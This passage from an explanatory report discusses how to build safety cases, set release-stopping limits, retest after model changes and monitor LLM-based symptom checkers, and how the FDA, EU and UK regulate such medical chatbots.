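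The last step is to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That depends on the size of the risk, how many people the checker leads to care they would otherwise have missed, and whether another affordable control would lower the risk further. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the same problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares these factors to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, since an error is more likely to cause harm when nobody is there to catch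 it. She also notes that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a system whose outputs vary, even though acceptance limits are supposed to follow from those requirements.

A safety case also depends on a complete list of hazards. A hazard that nobody thought of will have no control and no test, but the safety case will look just as convincing. Clinicians and testers from outside the development team should therefore try to add to the list before they check the evidence.

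### What should stop a release

Each stage of testing exposes more people to the system, so a company should decide beforehand which results would stop it from moving to the next stage. The limits in this table are illustrations, since no regulator has set any for symptom checkers that use LLMs.

| Stage | What it adds | Result that should stop progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written cases | Many emergencies with agreed answers | The company can't show that under-triage of emergencies is below its limit, such as Verily's 5% |
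| Simulated dialogues | Whether the system asks the right questions and records the answers correctly | The system exceeds the limit for any serious hazard, or clinicians find dangerous advice that no control addresses |
| Supervised use | Real patients, with a clinician ready to step in | A clinician has to correct advice that would have kept someone with an emergency at home |
| Limited release | Ordinary use without a clinician | The advice probably contributed to a death or serious injury, or too few users respond to follow-up to tell |
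| Monitoring after full release | Rare failures and changes over time | Serious harm or a failed retest, after which the company restores an earlier version or withdraws the feature |

Verily's test combined the first two stages, and the system did not meet the limits for under-triage. Patwardhan treats the result as a reason to refine the product and describes the test as a step before studies with real patients. The refined version should be tested on new cases. Asgari and colleagues also stopped a change early. Their two-step method of writing clinical notes sharply increased major errors, and they judged the increase too large to proceed to a clinical safety assessment.

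The FDA's paper contains a similar sequence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten areas for testing without patients, including recognizing danger, resisting over-reassurance, asking follow-up questions, and giving consistent answers when the wording changes. Five kinds of clinical test could follow, ranging from a review of past patients' messages to a prospective study. One is shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care but nobody sees its output. This works well for software that reads a finished message but poorly for a chatbot that interviews patients, because they can't answer questions they don't see. The test would therefore miss the step at which many errors arise.

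A limited release can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it may include too few emergencies to measure the miss rate well. If 0.5% of symptom checks concern a life-threatening problem, 10,000 users would include about 50 such emergencies. The system could handle all 50 correctly and still have a true miss rate of up to 6%. The company therefore needs the earlier stages to show that the miss rate is low.

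Developers have published parts of this evidence, including OpenAI's HealthBench scores, Google's AMIE study and Fitbit trial, and Amazon's test with simulated patients. None of these shows how often a system under-triages emergencies. Verily's study comes closest to what a safety case needs, because Verily fixed the version and the limits in advance and reported a failure. Even so, none of these publications, including Verily's, is a full safety case, which would list the hazards and give evidence that the controls for each one work.

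### When the model changes

Most of this evidence applies only to the version that the company tested. A new model may ask different questions, interpret "not really" differently or have a different threshold for recommending emergency care. Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model, as Asgari and colleagues found with clinical notes. That is why, according to Innolitics, the FDA's paper focuses testing on "the final user-facing device", including its prompts and safeguards, rather than on the underlying model alone.

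Differences between the tested version and the product can be easy to overlook. Verily designed its assistant to retrieve and summarize a user's medical records, but in the test it received the medical history through a fixed set of fields. Even if the assistant had passed, the test would not have shown whether it makes mistakes when retrieving or summarizing records, such as listing a condition the patient denied having as a current one.

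Many companies build on a model they don't own, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that they may have little insight into its updates. They can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to announce changes. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, proposed in 2024 that these companies also rerun a set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to that information in their own applications.

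Retesting should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose each version misses 8 of 400 emergencies, but only three of the misses are the same. The miss rate hasn't changed, yet the new version misses five emergencies that the old one caught. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because an LLM's answers vary, so the company should run both versions several times. It should also keep some cases hidden from the developers.

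Repeating the whole testing programme for every small change would discourage useful fixes. One way to avoid this is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The regulator reviews the plan along with the product. Under such a plan, a change of wording in a menu might need only a short test, while a new model would go back to written cases and simulated dialogues. According to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020.

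### Finding the failures that tests missed

Incident reports can reveal hazards that the company left off its list, but they greatly undercount harm, so a month without reports is weak evidence of safety. A patient who dies at home can't report bad advice, and one who recovers may never learn that the advice was wrong.

Checking a random sample of conversations finds few missed emergencies either. If 0.5% of conversations concern an emergency and the system misses 5% of those, clinicians would have to read 4,000 conversations, on average, to find one missed emergency. They would do better to search for conversations in which a patient mentioned a red flag and still received mild advice. That search would not find the woman with the blood clot, because she never mentioned her calf. To find cases like hers, the company has to ask users some days later whether they saw a doctor and what the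 diagnosis was.

To investigate an incident, the company needs the full conversation, any medical records that the system used, and the exact version of the model and prompt. It can then try to reproduce the failure, correct its estimate of the hazard and add the case to its tests. The Swedish researchers similarly built test cases from reports of harmful telephone triage.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. In the EU, the general limit for serious incidents is 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health. These duties don't apply to a chatbot that isn't legally a medical device.

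### Which symptom checkers need approval?

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, as the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, which meets the definition of a device according to a transcript of the guidance in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

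Not every product that meets the definition needs approval. Under a policy called enforcement discretion, the FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements for certain low-risk devices. Companies can sell these devices without advance approval, according to the US National Institutes of Health in *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024). One of the FDA's examples is software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. Many of the older questionnaires fit that description, but it is much less clear that it covers an LLM that chooses its own questions and advises someone with chest pain to stay at home.

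A separate FDA policy, updated in January 2026, covers low-risk general wellness products, such as apps that encourage exercise or better sleep. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies relying on the policy to avoid claims about specific diseases, and ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises them to avoid features that could imply a diagnosis. A symptom checker that lists pulmonary embolism as a possible cause of chest pain would be unlikely to qualify.

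Commercial chatbots, the most widely used systems, don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. It quoted a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a device with an LLM function. It also describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so the two sources may define generative AI differently. Neither suggests that the FDA has approved an LLM that interviews members of the public about whatever symptoms they have.

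The August discussion paper changes none of this. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the comment period closed on October 19. Covington points out that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, and says formal policy could take months or years.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Such software generally belongs in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organization called a notified body must assess software in any of these classes before it is sold. Some older products that companies certified themselves under the previous rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions and don't change significantly. Replacing a questionnaire with an LLM would probably count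 as a significant change.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements, including risk management and human oversight, for AI in devices that need this independent assessment. These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026. The law as passed in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that to August 2028.

Great Britain has its own device regulations, which date from 2002 and are based on older EU law. Since June 2025, they have included stronger requirements for monitoring products after sale. England also has a standard, DCB0129, that requires something very close to the safety case described above. A company that supplies health software to the National Health Service (NHS) must keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report, and a registered clinician must oversee the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, puts similar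 duties on the NHS organization that uses the software. These standards apply to publicly funded care, so a chatbot that people download for themselves can fall outside them even if it gives the same advice.

### "For information only"

Whether the law treats a product as a medical device depends heavily on what its maker intends it to do, so a company can try to avoid device regulation by stating that its chatbot only provides information. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. According to Law360, OpenAI's usage policy also prohibits using its products for medical advice that requires a professional licence.

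A disclaimer that a product is not a medical device counts as evidence of the maker's intent, but it doesn't settle the question. Regulators can also look at advertising, instructions and how the product works. British guidance, for example, doesn't accept such a disclaimer if the maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. A company that advertises help with deciding whether to go to hospital would therefore have trouble relying on one. The maker of a chatbot offered for everything from recipes to computer code has a stronger argument that its product is not a medical device, even though a user with chest pain may get the same reply from both products.

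For products that are devices, a disclaimer does little to lower the risk. Under the FDA's proposed approach, as Innolitics describes it, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive if the advice still steers the user towards an action. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain would be high-risk even though it is only information. The FDA would consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since one that starts with general facts can end in a recommendation. It would also count sending everyone to hospital as a harm.

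In a safety case, a disclaimer is a weak control because it leaves the advice unchanged and relies on a frightened or reassured user to discount it. A company that wants to count a disclaimer as a control should test whether people who see it are more likely to seek care after receiving bad advice.

### The dispute over approval

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, since developers are best placed to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest US physicians' association, calls for oversight in proportion to risk. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, said independent evaluation "should be routine,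 not optional", but he didn't ask for approval before release. His comment comes from a Mount Sinai press release about the ChatGPT Health study, quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*.

The case for requiring approval before release is strongest where users can't detect a mistake. A physician can ignore a poor list of diagnoses, but the woman with the blood clot couldn't know what the chatbot had left out. A popular chatbot can also repeat an error many thousands of times before anyone notices. Without an outside check, the company that profits from the release chooses the test, sets the acceptable error rate and decides whether to publish the result.

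The business lobby's main argument is that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), while supporting the aim of safe and effective devices. It mentions underserved communities as one group that could benefit from the tools. For someone who lives hours from a clinic or can't afford a visit, the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be a web search or no advice at all. If a chatbot gets more people with emergencies to hospital than it keeps away, each month of delay leads to more deaths.

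The two sides would need to settle that "if", and no trial has yet done so. Poor access also makes bad advice more dangerous. Patients in the AMIE study had an appointment within days, when a clinician could correct a mistake. People with no doctor have the most to gain from good advice, but they are also the least likely to recover from bad advice, so evidence from well-served patients can't settle the question for them.

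Innolitics argues for moving much of the burden of testing to the period after release. A study before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures that no one predicted. Innolitics sells services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound. However, monitoring detects harm only after some patients have been harmed, and only if the company finds them. The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice and might need new legal powers for the monitoring.

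Strict approval could also give companies an incentive to avoid medical claims if it applied only to products with an openly medical purpose. A careful symptom checker would face years of review, while a general chatbot could answer the same questions without any. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, already describes most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would remove the incentive, but regulators would have to decide which of a general chatbot's many uses to test.

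There are options between full approval and none. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets selected companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorization before sale, which resembles the limited release described above. The FDA is also considering using the same tests for different products. An independent body could run such tests on general chatbots too, without first settling whether they are medical devices. It would have to keep the test cases secret, replace them regularly, and have access to the version the public uses.
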